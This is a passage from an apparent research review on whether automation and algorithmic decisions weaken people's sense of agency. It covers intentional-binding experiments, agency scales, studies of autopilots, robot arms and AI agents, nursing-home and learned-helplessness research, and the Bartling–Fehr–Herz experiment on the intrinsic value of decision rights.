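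To see whether the action had to be voluntary, the experimenters also used magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make each participant's hand twitch, again with a tone 250 milliseconds later. As a control, they applied the pulse elsewhere on the head, where it made a click but caused no movement. The table gives the average change from the baseline in milliseconds. A plus sign means people perceived the event later than when it occurred alone.

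| What came before the tone | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Change in the perceived interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 | −46 | −61 |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 | +31 | +58 |
| Click without movement | −7 | −8 | −1 |

When people pressed voluntarily, the press seemed 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than they really were. The perceived interval therefore shrank by 61 milliseconds, about a quarter of its true length. After a twitch, it grew by almost as much. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects and perhaps pushes apart events that a person cannot have caused.

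In a second experiment, twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the action by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively, so the effect had almost vanished at the longest delay. Moore and Obhi report that other researchers have found binding at delays of up to four seconds, but that is still far shorter than the wait for a letter.

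Many later studies do without the clock and simply ask people to estimate the interval. The calculation is then

binding = actual interval − perceived interval

In an experiment reported in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013), 19 people pressed a button or tapped their own arm, and either action caused a beep 250 milliseconds later. Binding was the amount by which they underestimated this interval. They perceived it as 207.08 milliseconds after a button press, a binding of 42.92 milliseconds, and as 140.53 milliseconds after a tap on the arm, a binding of 109.47 milliseconds. Coyle took the stronger binding as a sign that people feel much more in control when they use their skin as the input device.

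Subtracting from the true interval can mislead, however, because people may underestimate intervals for reasons unrelated to agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, used delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, which average about 467. In their first experiment, people who pressed a virtual button estimated the delay before a tone at 271 milliseconds on average, which would mean 196 milliseconds of binding. But people who only saw the button go down by itself estimated 308, so pressing the button could account for only 37 of the 196 milliseconds (308 − 271).

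### Agency or causality?

There is now no scientific consensus that binding is a robust measure of the sense of agency, though Coyle wrote in 2013 that there was. Critics suspect that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, even when their own action isn't the cause.

Marc Buehner of Cardiff University tested this in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, people had to predict when a light would flash after a signal light, their own button press, or a machine's button press. They expected the flash sooner after a button press than after the signal light, but it made no significant difference whether they or the machine had pressed the button. Buehner concluded that binding results from causation in general and that intentional action is a special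 case.

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, identified a flaw in the usual experiment, in which people act in one condition and only watch or listen in the other. Moving can itself change how people perceive time, so a difference between the conditions need not come from agency. The researchers first ran an experiment of this type with 40 people and found the usual binding. They then had people press a button in both conditions, and each press was followed by a change in the colour of a picture. In one condition, the picture changed only after a press. In the other, it had been changing at random all along, so it seemed that it would have changed anyway. People reported feeling responsible for the change in the first condition but not in the second, yet binding did not differ between the two.

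Moore and Obhi defend the measure, arguing that binding requires both causality and intention. They cite an experiment in which one disc on a screen either struck a second and launched it or moved off without touching it. People showed binding only when they had moved the first disc themselves and it hit the second. When the computer moved it, they still judged that the first disc had caused the second to move, but the interval did not seem shorter to them.

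Wiesing and Zimmermann tried to replicate a 2019 virtual-reality experiment in which people showed as much binding when they watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. In three experiments with 26 people each, they could not reproduce that result. People estimated the delay as about 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds shorter when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the hand press it. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention matters for binding. They had suspected that a statistical artefact explained the earlier result, but their data did not support this, and they tentatively suggested differences in hand-tracking equipment instead.

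The two sets of results may be compatible. Wiesing and Zimmermann compared pressing a button with watching, so their participants differed in whether they moved as well as in whether they felt responsible. Gutzeit and colleagues kept the movement constant and varied only the sense of responsibility. Perhaps moving strengthens binding and feeling responsible does not. One experiment that Moore and Obhi describe is hard to explain this way. Participants' key presses always produced the tone, but a cue led them to believe that either they or a partner would be responsible for it. Binding was stronger when they believed they were responsible. Believing that one is responsible may therefore affect binding, though it is unclear how reliably. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a critical review, finds that where studies did detect an influence of intention, it was rather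 small.

The involuntary twitches are the strongest evidence for a link with agency, but they also have another explanation. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* derives both the shrinking and the stretching of the interval from the same belief, that the first event caused the tone. In the model, people perceive a twitch with a longer delay than a key press, and this is enough to reverse the effect. Haggard and colleagues did find that participants reported a twitch on its own 83 milliseconds late on average, compared with 6 milliseconds for a key press.

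Binding may not match how much control people report. Patients with schizophrenia who have unusual experiences of agency typically report less control over their actions, yet Moore and Obhi report that patients show stronger binding than healthy people. They report that ketamine, a drug that can mimic some features of the illness, also strengthens binding in healthy volunteers. The measure also depends on details of the apparatus. In a doctoral thesis, Ivanof (2021) found that changing the speed or radius of the Libet clock changed the amount of binding.

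On balance, a change in binding is weak evidence that people feel more or less in control, unless the researchers also asked them how in control they felt. This matters for studies of operators, which often use binding to compare levels of automation.

### Asking people

The simplest alternative is to ask people straight after the event, for example, how much control they had on a scale from 0 to 100. Schreiner and colleagues did this in their target experiment, and Gutzeit and colleagues asked people how responsible they felt. Such ratings measure the judgement of agency, and researchers can collect them for any outcome, however slow. But people have to work out what to say, and what they think the researcher expects may influence their answers.

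Questionnaires ask about a person's agency in general. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) developed the most widely translated of these in *The Sense of Agency Scale*. They tested 36 statements on 236 people from a student pool in Israel and kept 13 of the statements. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The answers showed that the statements fell into two groups, which they called the sense of positive agency and the sense of negative agency. The first includes "I am in full control of what I do" and "Things I do are subject only to my free will", and the second includes "My actions just happen without my intention" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary".

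A person can score fairly high on both positive and negative agency, since the correlation between the two scores was −0.39, where −1 would mean that one could be calculated from the other. When 91 of the respondents took the questionnaire again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative. A second study, with 408 people from an online panel, found the same two groups of statements after Tapal and colleagues dropped two ambiguous ones. Researchers have since found these groups in other languages, including in a Japanese version that Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency*, gave to 8,237 people. Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, found that scores on the German version were only moderately stable over time. They describe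 the negative score as a measure of feeling existentially helpless.

Tapal and colleagues wanted to separate people's belief in their own agency from their confidence that they will get what they want. They compared their scale with an older questionnaire on locus of control, which measures whether people think outcomes in their lives depend on themselves or on outside forces. People who attributed outcomes more to outside forces tended to score lower on positive agency and higher on negative agency, but the correlations were modest (−0.35 and 0.33). Tapal and colleagues took the modest correlations as a success because they suggest that the scale measures something other than locus of control.

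For the agency argument, it is closer to a drawback. The payroll manager could fully agree that she is the author of her actions and still feel that nothing she did made any difference to the company. The scale is designed to give her a high score. Scores are also meant to be stable, so one rejection should hardly change hers, though years of being turned away by systems she can't question conceivably might. The only statement close to her complaint is "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else", which describes something much more extreme than an unexplained rejection.

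### Do the measures agree?

If binding and ratings both measured the sense of agency, people who showed more binding should also report more control. Kong reports that studies have generally found no such correlation, as do Tapal and colleagues. But *Beyond the "urge to move"*, a review of objective measures of agency, notes that binding has been related to explicit judgements of control in some cases. Experimenters can also change the amount of binding by changing what people believe about their own part in an event, which suggests at least some connection.

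A common reply is that the two kinds of measure should not be expected to agree, because they measure different things. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* treats questionnaires as a measure of the judgement of agency and binding as a measure of the feeling. This fits the distinction that Synofzik and colleagues drew, although they warned in 2013 that binding might have more to do with causality than with agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite evidence that binding measured with the Libet clock does not correlate with binding measured by interval estimation. The difference between feeling and judgement can't explain this, because both methods are supposed to measure the feeling.

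Even if the reply were right, it would do little to support the agency argument. It would show that binding measures a feeling that lasts a fraction of a second, but the argument depends on what people believe when they think back on a decision. Asking a well-worded question is probably a better way to measure that belief than having people report times on a clock, even though their answers may be biased.

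### Decisions that other people make

None of these measures captures a person's sense of agency over a decision that someone else makes about her. Binding requires an effect within seconds of a movement. Laboratory ratings concern tones, colours and targets that a participant's own action is supposed to control. The Sense of Agency Scale covers a person's control over her mind, body and immediate surroundings. The locus of control questionnaire is closer because it concerns outcomes, but it covers life in general and could not be used to distinguish a human decision from an automated one.

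Researchers who study decision subjects therefore have to write their own questions, and the wording can determine the answer. Almost any job applicant is likely to answer no to "Did you feel in control?", because the company was always going to decide. "Did you feel that the company took your views seriously?" is about respect, not agency. Researchers interested in agency could ask how much difference an applicant thinks her own actions, such as explaining an employment gap or asking for a review, made to the decision.

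A rejected applicant's answer about how much control she felt would be more informative if researchers could compare it with how much she actually had. For example, they could randomly offer rejected applicants either a human review or a way to correct their files. They would still have to compare people with the same outcome. Otherwise, the option that got more people hired might seem to give them more agency simply because more of them were pleased.

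## Does automation weaken the sense of agency?

The agency argument requires that full automation weakens people's sense of agency over decisions about them. For more than a decade, researchers have tested the related claim that people feel less in control of a machine when it does more of the work. This claim usually holds, but almost everyone tested was operating the machine rather than affected by its decisions.

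### Autopilots and mouse pointers

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the task was to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after engagement, saying whether the manoeuvre had worked.

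Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker intentional binding. Within each person, the estimates and ratings were closely related across the four levels of automation, with an average correlation of −0.84.

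Participants did not press a button at the highest level of automation, so the difference between moving and watching could explain part of that result. But the other three levels all ended with the same button press, and the delay estimates still differed between them. Oddly, automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay, where binding is usually strongest. The ratings are easier to interpret and less surprising, since people who had done less of the work correctly said they had caused less.

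Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, found that the sense of agency dropped once automation passed a threshold, whereas Berberian and colleagues had found a gradual decline. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they chose, and heard a beep up to 700 milliseconds later. In some blocks an algorithm helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target. At the strongest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. People underestimated the delay before the beep by an average of 16.8 milliseconds without help and 16.3 with mild help. They overestimated it by 9.9 milliseconds with medium help and 4.5 with strong help.

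Only the step from mild to medium help made a significant difference. Coyle and colleagues suggested that a computer can help people up to some tipping point without weakening their sense of agency. Participants' comments indicate that they noticed even the mild help, so the tipping point is not simply where help becomes noticeable. But the evidence for a tipping point is a 26-millisecond shift in binding, and the researchers did not ask people how much control they felt.

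Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on operators, lists several studies that found a loss of agency and several that found a gain. In a 2015 experiment, people steered a dot that responded late, which made the task very hard. They reported more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out all of them. They had less control over each movement but probably more over where the dot ended up. This fits Schreiner and colleagues' finding that people feel more agency when they get what they wanted.

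### Giving a computer an instruction

In all these tasks except full autopilot, the participant still operated the controls. With many newer systems, people say what they want and the computer acts for them. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports two online experiments on this kind of delegation, adapted from a 2014 experiment by Roland Pfister and colleagues. In the 2014 experiment, one person (the leader) pressed a button, which prompted a second person (the follower) to press another. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the effect of that action.

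Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Each trial of their first experiment, with 36 people, went as follows:

1. The participant pressed a key.
2. A beep sounded 200 to 700 milliseconds later.
3. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
4. After another 200 to 700 milliseconds, a square on the screen moved in that direction.
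5. The participant estimated the length of one of these three intervals.

In half of the 120 trials, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named the same direction. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Didion and colleagues call these specific and general instructions. Participants perceived the interval between the key press and the beep as shorter than it was, and the interval between the voice and the movement as longer. They did not significantly misjudge the middle interval. The type of instruction made no difference.

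The researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in the task. Participants had no reason to care where the square went, and the computer responded to the beep rather than directly to the person. In the second experiment, 50 people played a simple game in which a ghost-shaped character moved left or right. One direction won ten points and the other lost ten. The voice now followed the key press directly, and the character moved 200 to 600 milliseconds after the voice. After each set of 18 trials, participants also rated how much they had caused the character's movement, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (entirely).

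The time estimates again showed binding between the key press and the voice, but none between the voice and the character's movement. Didion and colleagues concluded that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to their instruction, but not over the final outcome. As before, specific instructions made no difference to binding.

Participants who had chosen the direction with an arrow key mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not, whether they won or lost points. By the formula for actual control, an arrow key gave people complete control over the direction (1 − 0 = 1) and the space bar gave them none. But the space bar did set the character moving, which is what the question literally asked about. People seem to have answered about the part of the outcome that mattered to them.

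Participants did not feel responsible for good outcomes that came by luck. The experiment cannot show whether people accept responsibility for bad outcomes they chose, because participants who could choose chose the points in 99% of trials, and the researchers dropped the rest.

The finding about the immediate feeling is less secure than the one about judgements. Didion and colleagues used a regression to correct the estimates for the length of each interval, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. These errors average zero across all the data by construction, so a result near zero means that people's estimates were typical for intervals of that length, even if they were too short. The researchers report that the raw errors showed a similar pattern. Movement could also explain the difference between the intervals more simply. The first began with the participant's own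 movement and the second with a sound, and Gutzeit and colleagues had already pointed out that moving can change how people perceive time.

### From key presses to AI agents

The result about judgements could matter for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's instructions. Suppose the recruiter tells an agent to reject everyone with a career gap of more than a year. If the result carries over, she will judge that she caused the payroll manager's rejection. If she only tells it to find the best fifty candidates, and it rejects people for career gaps without being told to, she may judge that the rejection was not her doing, although nobody would have been rejected without her instruction. Didion and colleagues say they cannot prove their results apply to weightier tasks, such as working with a personal agent or remote surgery.

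They recommend that designers who want people to take responsibility add "friction", such as a pause that makes people think about what they are about to cause, rather than count on an immediate feeling of agency. The experiments did not test any such device, and a button marked "approve" may not be enough. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), people described one recent task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. They tended to feel that work was theirs when they had led the process or rewritten the output, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of things they could not have made without AI. Ownership of a piece of work differs from agency over an outcome, but both seem to depend on having made the important choices.

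Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should keep the power to make consequential decisions. The paper recommends letting users set points at which an agent must stop for approval. These checkpoints would keep the recruiter in charge of rejections, but if Wei and colleagues are right, she might still not think of those decisions as her own.

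For the agency argument, it also matters whether people feel less agency because a computer carries out their instructions or because they don't carry them out themselves. Didion and colleagues did not test a human follower for comparison, and their results resemble what Pfister and colleagues found between two people. Direct comparisons have produced mixed results. In a 2011 experiment that Didion and colleagues describe, people showed binding when they acted with a human partner but not with a computer. But in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), people steered a cursor alone, jointly with a computer and jointly with another person, and the type of partner had no overall effect on binding.

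### Robot arms and household robots

Robots that help disabled or elderly people make the trade-off between help and control easy to see. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. The arm's direction blended the person's command with the computer's:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

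The person steers alone when α is 0. When α is 1, the computer sets the direction, though the arm still moves only while the person uses the joystick. Suppose she pushes straight ahead and the computer's command is equally strong but points left. The arm then moves 18 degrees left of straight ahead if α is 0.25, and 72 degrees left if it is 0.75.

Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". As α rose, their ratings fell and the arm took a shorter path to the object. Across trials, sense of agency correlated with path length at 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. Ratings were also lower when the arm departed further from what the person had commanded. This suggests that a robot could do a lot without weakening a person's sense of agency, as long as it moved the way they wanted. In some trials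 with a high α, the arm took a nearly optimal path and the person's rating stayed above neutral.

In a second part of the study, participants set α with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, around 1 (full automation) in 20% and at 0 (no automation) in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 and people often left it alone, so the middle settings may not reflect a preference. Still, people chose full automation about four times as often as none, so many of them apparently accepted a weaker sense of agency in return for an easier task.

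Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied who controls a robot as well as how much it does by itself. They described four versions of a household robot to 21 people, who imagined using each one and rated, from 1 to 5, six statements adapted from the Sense of Agency Scale. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Who is in charge of the robot | Does it act by itself? | Predicted sense of agency |
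|---|---|---|
| The user, by remote control | No | 3.4 |
| The user, who teaches it by demonstration | Yes | 2.5 |
| A professional operator, by remote control | No | 1.4 |
| The manufacturer, who programmed it | Yes | 1.5 |

The model starts from 3.365 for a robot that the user steers. It subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts by itself and 1.996 if a third party is in charge, and adds back 0.980 if both are true. For the fully autonomous robot this gives

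3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = 1.484

Autonomy therefore lowered the sense of agency only when the user would otherwise have been in charge. When somebody else would have been in charge, it made no significant difference whether that person steered the robot or it ran by itself. Trust had a larger effect. For a user who trusted the professional operator, the model's estimate for the operator's robot rises by 1.25 to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the user teaches.

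Participants also wanted more control when more was at stake. For watering plants and fetching the post, they preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. These findings come from a small group of people aged 18 to 34, most of them women, who were imagining robots they had never used.

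### Composing, writing and deciding with AI

Experiments with generative AI suggest that people's sense of agency weakens more when the AI does more of the work. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 students composed 30 seconds of music with AI. The AI offered some students chords and short continuations, gave others whole phrases to rework, and gave the rest a finished piece that they could edit once. Between the lowest and highest levels of automation, the average sense of agency on a seven-point scale fell from 4.96 to 3.92 among novices and from 5.18 to 3.45 among students with at least six years of musical training. The paper's explanation is that experts feel threatened when a system leaves their skills unused.

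The sense of agency also seems to depend on whether the person or the AI takes the lead. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), twelve people replied to emails in three ways: without AI, by prompting an AI, and by answering an AI's questions. They reported less agency and less control when answering questions than when using either of the other methods. In contrast, designers in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) reported no significant loss of agency when they used a language model to rethink a design problem. As the title indicates, the model did not help them much, which may be why they reported no significant loss.

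The effect may vary with a person's circumstances. Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, studied 462 people who wrote with an AI. Those with jobs shifted towards believing that outcomes depend on themselves, while unemployed people tended to feel less agency. The researchers could not randomly assign employment status, so other differences between the groups may explain this. If the result holds up, it is worrying because people looking for work are also the ones who face screening programs.

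None of these studies measured agency over a life-affecting decision. Kong predicts, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that suggestions from AI will weaken people's sense of making up their own minds but leave their sense of agency over outcomes unchanged. Testing this could be difficult because people may not notice how much they delegate. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's estimates of their AI use with their usage records and found that they underestimated how often they asked it subjective personal questions. One participant said that under stress or before big decisions "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me". Many participants wanted to cut back after seeing the figures.

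Over longer periods, people may feel that AI gives them more agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. They most often reported feeling better able to shape their lives, which is broader than feeling in control of a particular action. One parent in Singapore learned enough about a son's autism from a chatbot to question clinicians, and no longer felt "out of control". Others used chatbots to make sense of job descriptions and tailor their applications.

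These users were dealing with professionals and employers who had power over them, so they resemble the payroll manager more than a pilot does. They felt stronger because the AI worked for them. But gains in dealing with institutions were rarer than other gains, and all the participants had already chosen to use chatbots every day. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not bring people any real power.

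### Operators and decision subjects

Nearly everyone in these experiments used a system for a purpose of their own, or one they had accepted for an hour in a laboratory. In the payroll manager's case, by contrast, the company uses the screening program to assess her.

Someone else decides either way, so the fair comparison for the person affected is between a human in charge and a machine in charge. Among these studies, the closest comparison is in the bottom half of Yang and colleagues' table, where people reported no more sense of agency when a stranger steered the robot than when it ran by itself. A small survey about imaginary robots can't settle the matter, but it doesn't support the premise that automation itself weakens the sense of agency.

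Decision subjects might also lose more of their sense of agency than operators do. The autopilot, the mouse pointer and the robot arm all helped people achieve their goals, which probably protected their sense of agency. A screening program serves the company, and it may stop an applicant from getting what she wants. Studies of helpful machines would miss this loss. But a recruiter works for the company too, so the loss might be just as great with a human.

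Most of the laboratory tasks were also brief and trivial compared with a job application, but even experiments about weightier decisions can be hard to apply. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults scenarios about AI-assisted legal decisions. The scenarios simultaneously varied what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how far anyone could intervene, so the study could not separate the effects of these factors.

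For these reasons, the experiments support the second premise of the agency argument only by analogy, and the analogy does not clearly favour a human decision. An applicant who submits a form resembles the player who presses the space bar, because she starts a process but cannot choose its direction. A specific action that determined the result gave players a judgement of agency, even though a computer carried it out. The payroll manager might gain the same judgement by correcting her own file, without a human decision-maker. Studies of people judged by algorithms can test this more directly.

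The experiments apply much more directly to the recruiter, who is an operator. If the program draws up the list of rejections and she only approves it, she will probably feel she had little part in the rejections. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* links a weak sense of agency to operators disengaging from their task and overlooking a system's errors. This could weaken any right that relies on human review, since the payroll manager needs a recruiter attentive enough to notice that the program has penalised her for looking after her father.

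## Do people need control over decisions about their lives?

The agency argument also requires that people have a strong interest in a sense of agency over decisions that affect their lives. Writers who call this interest a need may mean that people want control, that they suffer without it, or that they value it for its own sake. Each of these claims can be true without the others. The payroll manager may want a say in the company's decision only because she thinks it would get her the job, so an offer made without her input would please her just as much. Years of having no say might damage her health even if she had stopped minding. She might also want to make a choice herself even if someone else would choose better and leaving it to them would do her no harm.

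Evidence that lacking control harms people would support the agency argument more strongly than evidence that people want control. The best-known evidence of this harm comes from a nursing home.

### Control in nursing homes

In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing left to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) reports their test of this idea. According to the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they picked two floors with similar residents in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned a treatment to each. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, while on the second floor she stressed the staff's responsibility for them. According to The Skeptic's *Hotels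 and houseplants*, residents on both floors received a houseplant, but only those on the fourth floor had to look after it, and the staff tended the other plants.

Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin found the fourth-floor residents more alert, more active and happier than the others. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in that group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. This result made the experiment famous, but Langer and Rodin had miscalculated its statistical significance. Correcting the error lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74, which raised the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 12. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* quotes Langer and Rodin's published correction, in which they call the outcome "only marginally significant" and ask for a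 more cautious interpretation.

The correction does not affect the findings about mood and activity. However, Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to floors rather than to individual residents, so the experiment in effect compared just two floors. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one of them could have produced a difference.

Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment in a retirement home at about the same time, in which students visited residents for two months. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Others had no say but knew in advance when their visitor would come. A third group received visits without warning, and a fourth received none. The residents who controlled their visits and those who only knew the times did about equally well, and both did better than the other two groups. If this result is right, some of the benefit that people attribute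 to control may come from knowing what will happen. A company could let job applicants know what to expect by publishing its screening rules.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back to the home two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the visits ended. The residents who had benefited from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. People may therefore suffer more from losing control than from never having had it. But each group had only about ten members, and the residents who had known the visiting times without choosing them also declined, so those who declined may just have missed something pleasant and reliable.

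### Learned helplessness

Experiments on animals separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the bad events. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported giving electric shocks to dogs held in harnesses. Some dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these was paired with a dog that received shocks of the same length but could not stop them. By the formula for actual control, the second dog's control over the shocks was zero. A day later, all the dogs could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, as did dogs that had received no shocks before, but most of the dogs that had lacked control hardly tried.

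Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference and expected the same in future. They called this learned helplessness. Other researchers found similar effects in people who had heard loud noise they could not turn off, and Seligman later developed the idea into a theory of depression.

In a 2016 review of fifty years of research, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that what animals learn is that they do have control. The passivity depends on a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, which becomes active during such events and inhibits attempts to escape. When animals can stop a shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and dampens the brainstem's response. A rat that has once controlled a shock also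 stays active after later shocks it cannot control.

The revision weakens the support that this research gives to the agency argument. Under the original theory, the payroll manager might learn that effort is useless from each decision she could not influence, including an unexplained rejection. Under the revised theory, she needs enough experience of controlling bad events, but she could gain it at work, at home or in an earlier dispute with a landlord. That would be a reason to worry about someone who has no control anywhere in her life, but it gives much less reason to think that everyone needs control over every important decision. Most of the evidence about the brain also comes from studies of rats and severe physical stress, which are very different from a person receiving a rejection email.

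### Autonomy as a basic need

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence (being able to do things effectively) and relatedness (being connected to other people). Deci and Ryan define needs as "innate psychological nutriments" that are essential for growth and well-being (quoted in Bartling, Fehr and Herz, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2013). In this sense, people need something if going without it harms them, whether or not they want it, as with vitamins.

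In 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed about a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, students who felt that their needs were satisfied reported greater well-being, even among those who said they did not much want autonomy. The survey cannot show that autonomy caused the well-being, since being cheerful may also make people feel freer.

In this theory, a person acts autonomously if she endorses what she is doing. Her behaviour counts as controlled if she acts because of pressure, such as a threat, a reward or guilt. Whether her actions bring about the outcomes she wants is a separate matter, closer to competence.

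Suppose a benefits office tells the payroll manager to send ten job applications a week or lose her payments. She keeps the payments if she obeys and loses them if she doesn't, so her actual control over them is complete (1 − 0 = 1). But she is not acting autonomously if she thinks most of the applications are pointless. A patient who trusts her surgeon and gladly leaves the details of an operation to him has little control over those details, but she is autonomous in the theory's sense.

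The payroll manager was also autonomous when she applied for the job, because she wanted it and nobody made her apply. The rejection may make her feel less competent, and an anonymous email may make her feel that she doesn't matter to anyone at the company, but neither feeling is a loss of autonomy. Defenders of a right to a human decision therefore cannot use the evidence on autonomy to show that people need to influence what an employer decides.

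The theory suggests how an organisation can support people's autonomy while keeping the decision to itself. In a 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues, people given a dull task were more likely to take it up willingly if the experimenter explained why it mattered, acknowledged that it might be boring, and avoided words like "should" and "must". A company could give reasons and word its letters considerately without having a human make its decisions.

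### How much is a decision worth?

People might value making a decision themselves even if having it made for them would do them no harm. This is hard to show, because people usually have practical reasons for wanting to decide. They know their own tastes, and they may not trust anyone else to act on them.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz devised an experiment to remove these reasons, and published the final version in 2014. Participants, mostly students in Zurich, played in pairs. One was the principal, who started with the right to run a project, and the other was the agent, who might take it over. The experiment ran as follows:

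1. The principal and the agent each privately chose one of two versions of the project and an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level was the percentage chance that the project would succeed, and higher effort cost more. Only the choices of whoever ended up in charge counted.
2. Without knowing what the agent had chosen, the principal named the lowest effort at which she would hand over the decision.
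3. If the agent's effort reached that minimum, he took charge. Otherwise she kept the decision.
4. After ten rounds with different payoffs, the principal saw twenty lotteries, two for each round. The control lottery had the payoffs and probabilities she had faced if she kept the decision. The delegation lottery had those she had faced if the agent only just met her minimum. The researchers did not tell her where the lotteries came from.
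5. For each lottery, she stated its certainty equivalent, the smallest certain payment she would accept in its place.

The principal's minimum marks the point at which she finds keeping the decision and handing it over equally attractive. If she cares only about the payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. If she also values being the one who decides, she will hand over the decision only for a better lottery. The difference measures the value of the right to decide:

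intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of control lottery

In one of the rounds, the project paid the principal 220 points if her preferred version succeeded, 190 if the agent's did, and 100 if either failed. Effort cost 0.01 times its square. Suppose a principal cares only about her own payoff and is neutral about risk, so a lottery is worth its average payoff to her. Her best effort is then 60, which costs 36 points, and keeping the decision is worth

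0.60 × 220 + 0.40 × 100 − 36 = 136

If the agent takes charge, he pays for the effort and picks the version he prefers. At an effort of 40, handing over the decision is worth

0.40 × 190 + 0.60 × 100 = 136

She should therefore accept any agent who chooses an effort of at least 40. Suppose she insists on 60 instead. The delegation lottery is then worth

0.60 × 190 + 0.40 × 100 = 154

and the intrinsic value of the decision to her is 154 − 136 = 18 points, or about 13% of what she gets by keeping it. Real participants are not all neutral about risk, which is why the researchers asked for certainty equivalents instead of calculating averages.

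On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, and most put a positive value on the right to decide. They valued it more when the stakes were higher and when the agent's interests were closer to their own. Bartling and colleagues had suspected that conflicting interests might drive the effect.

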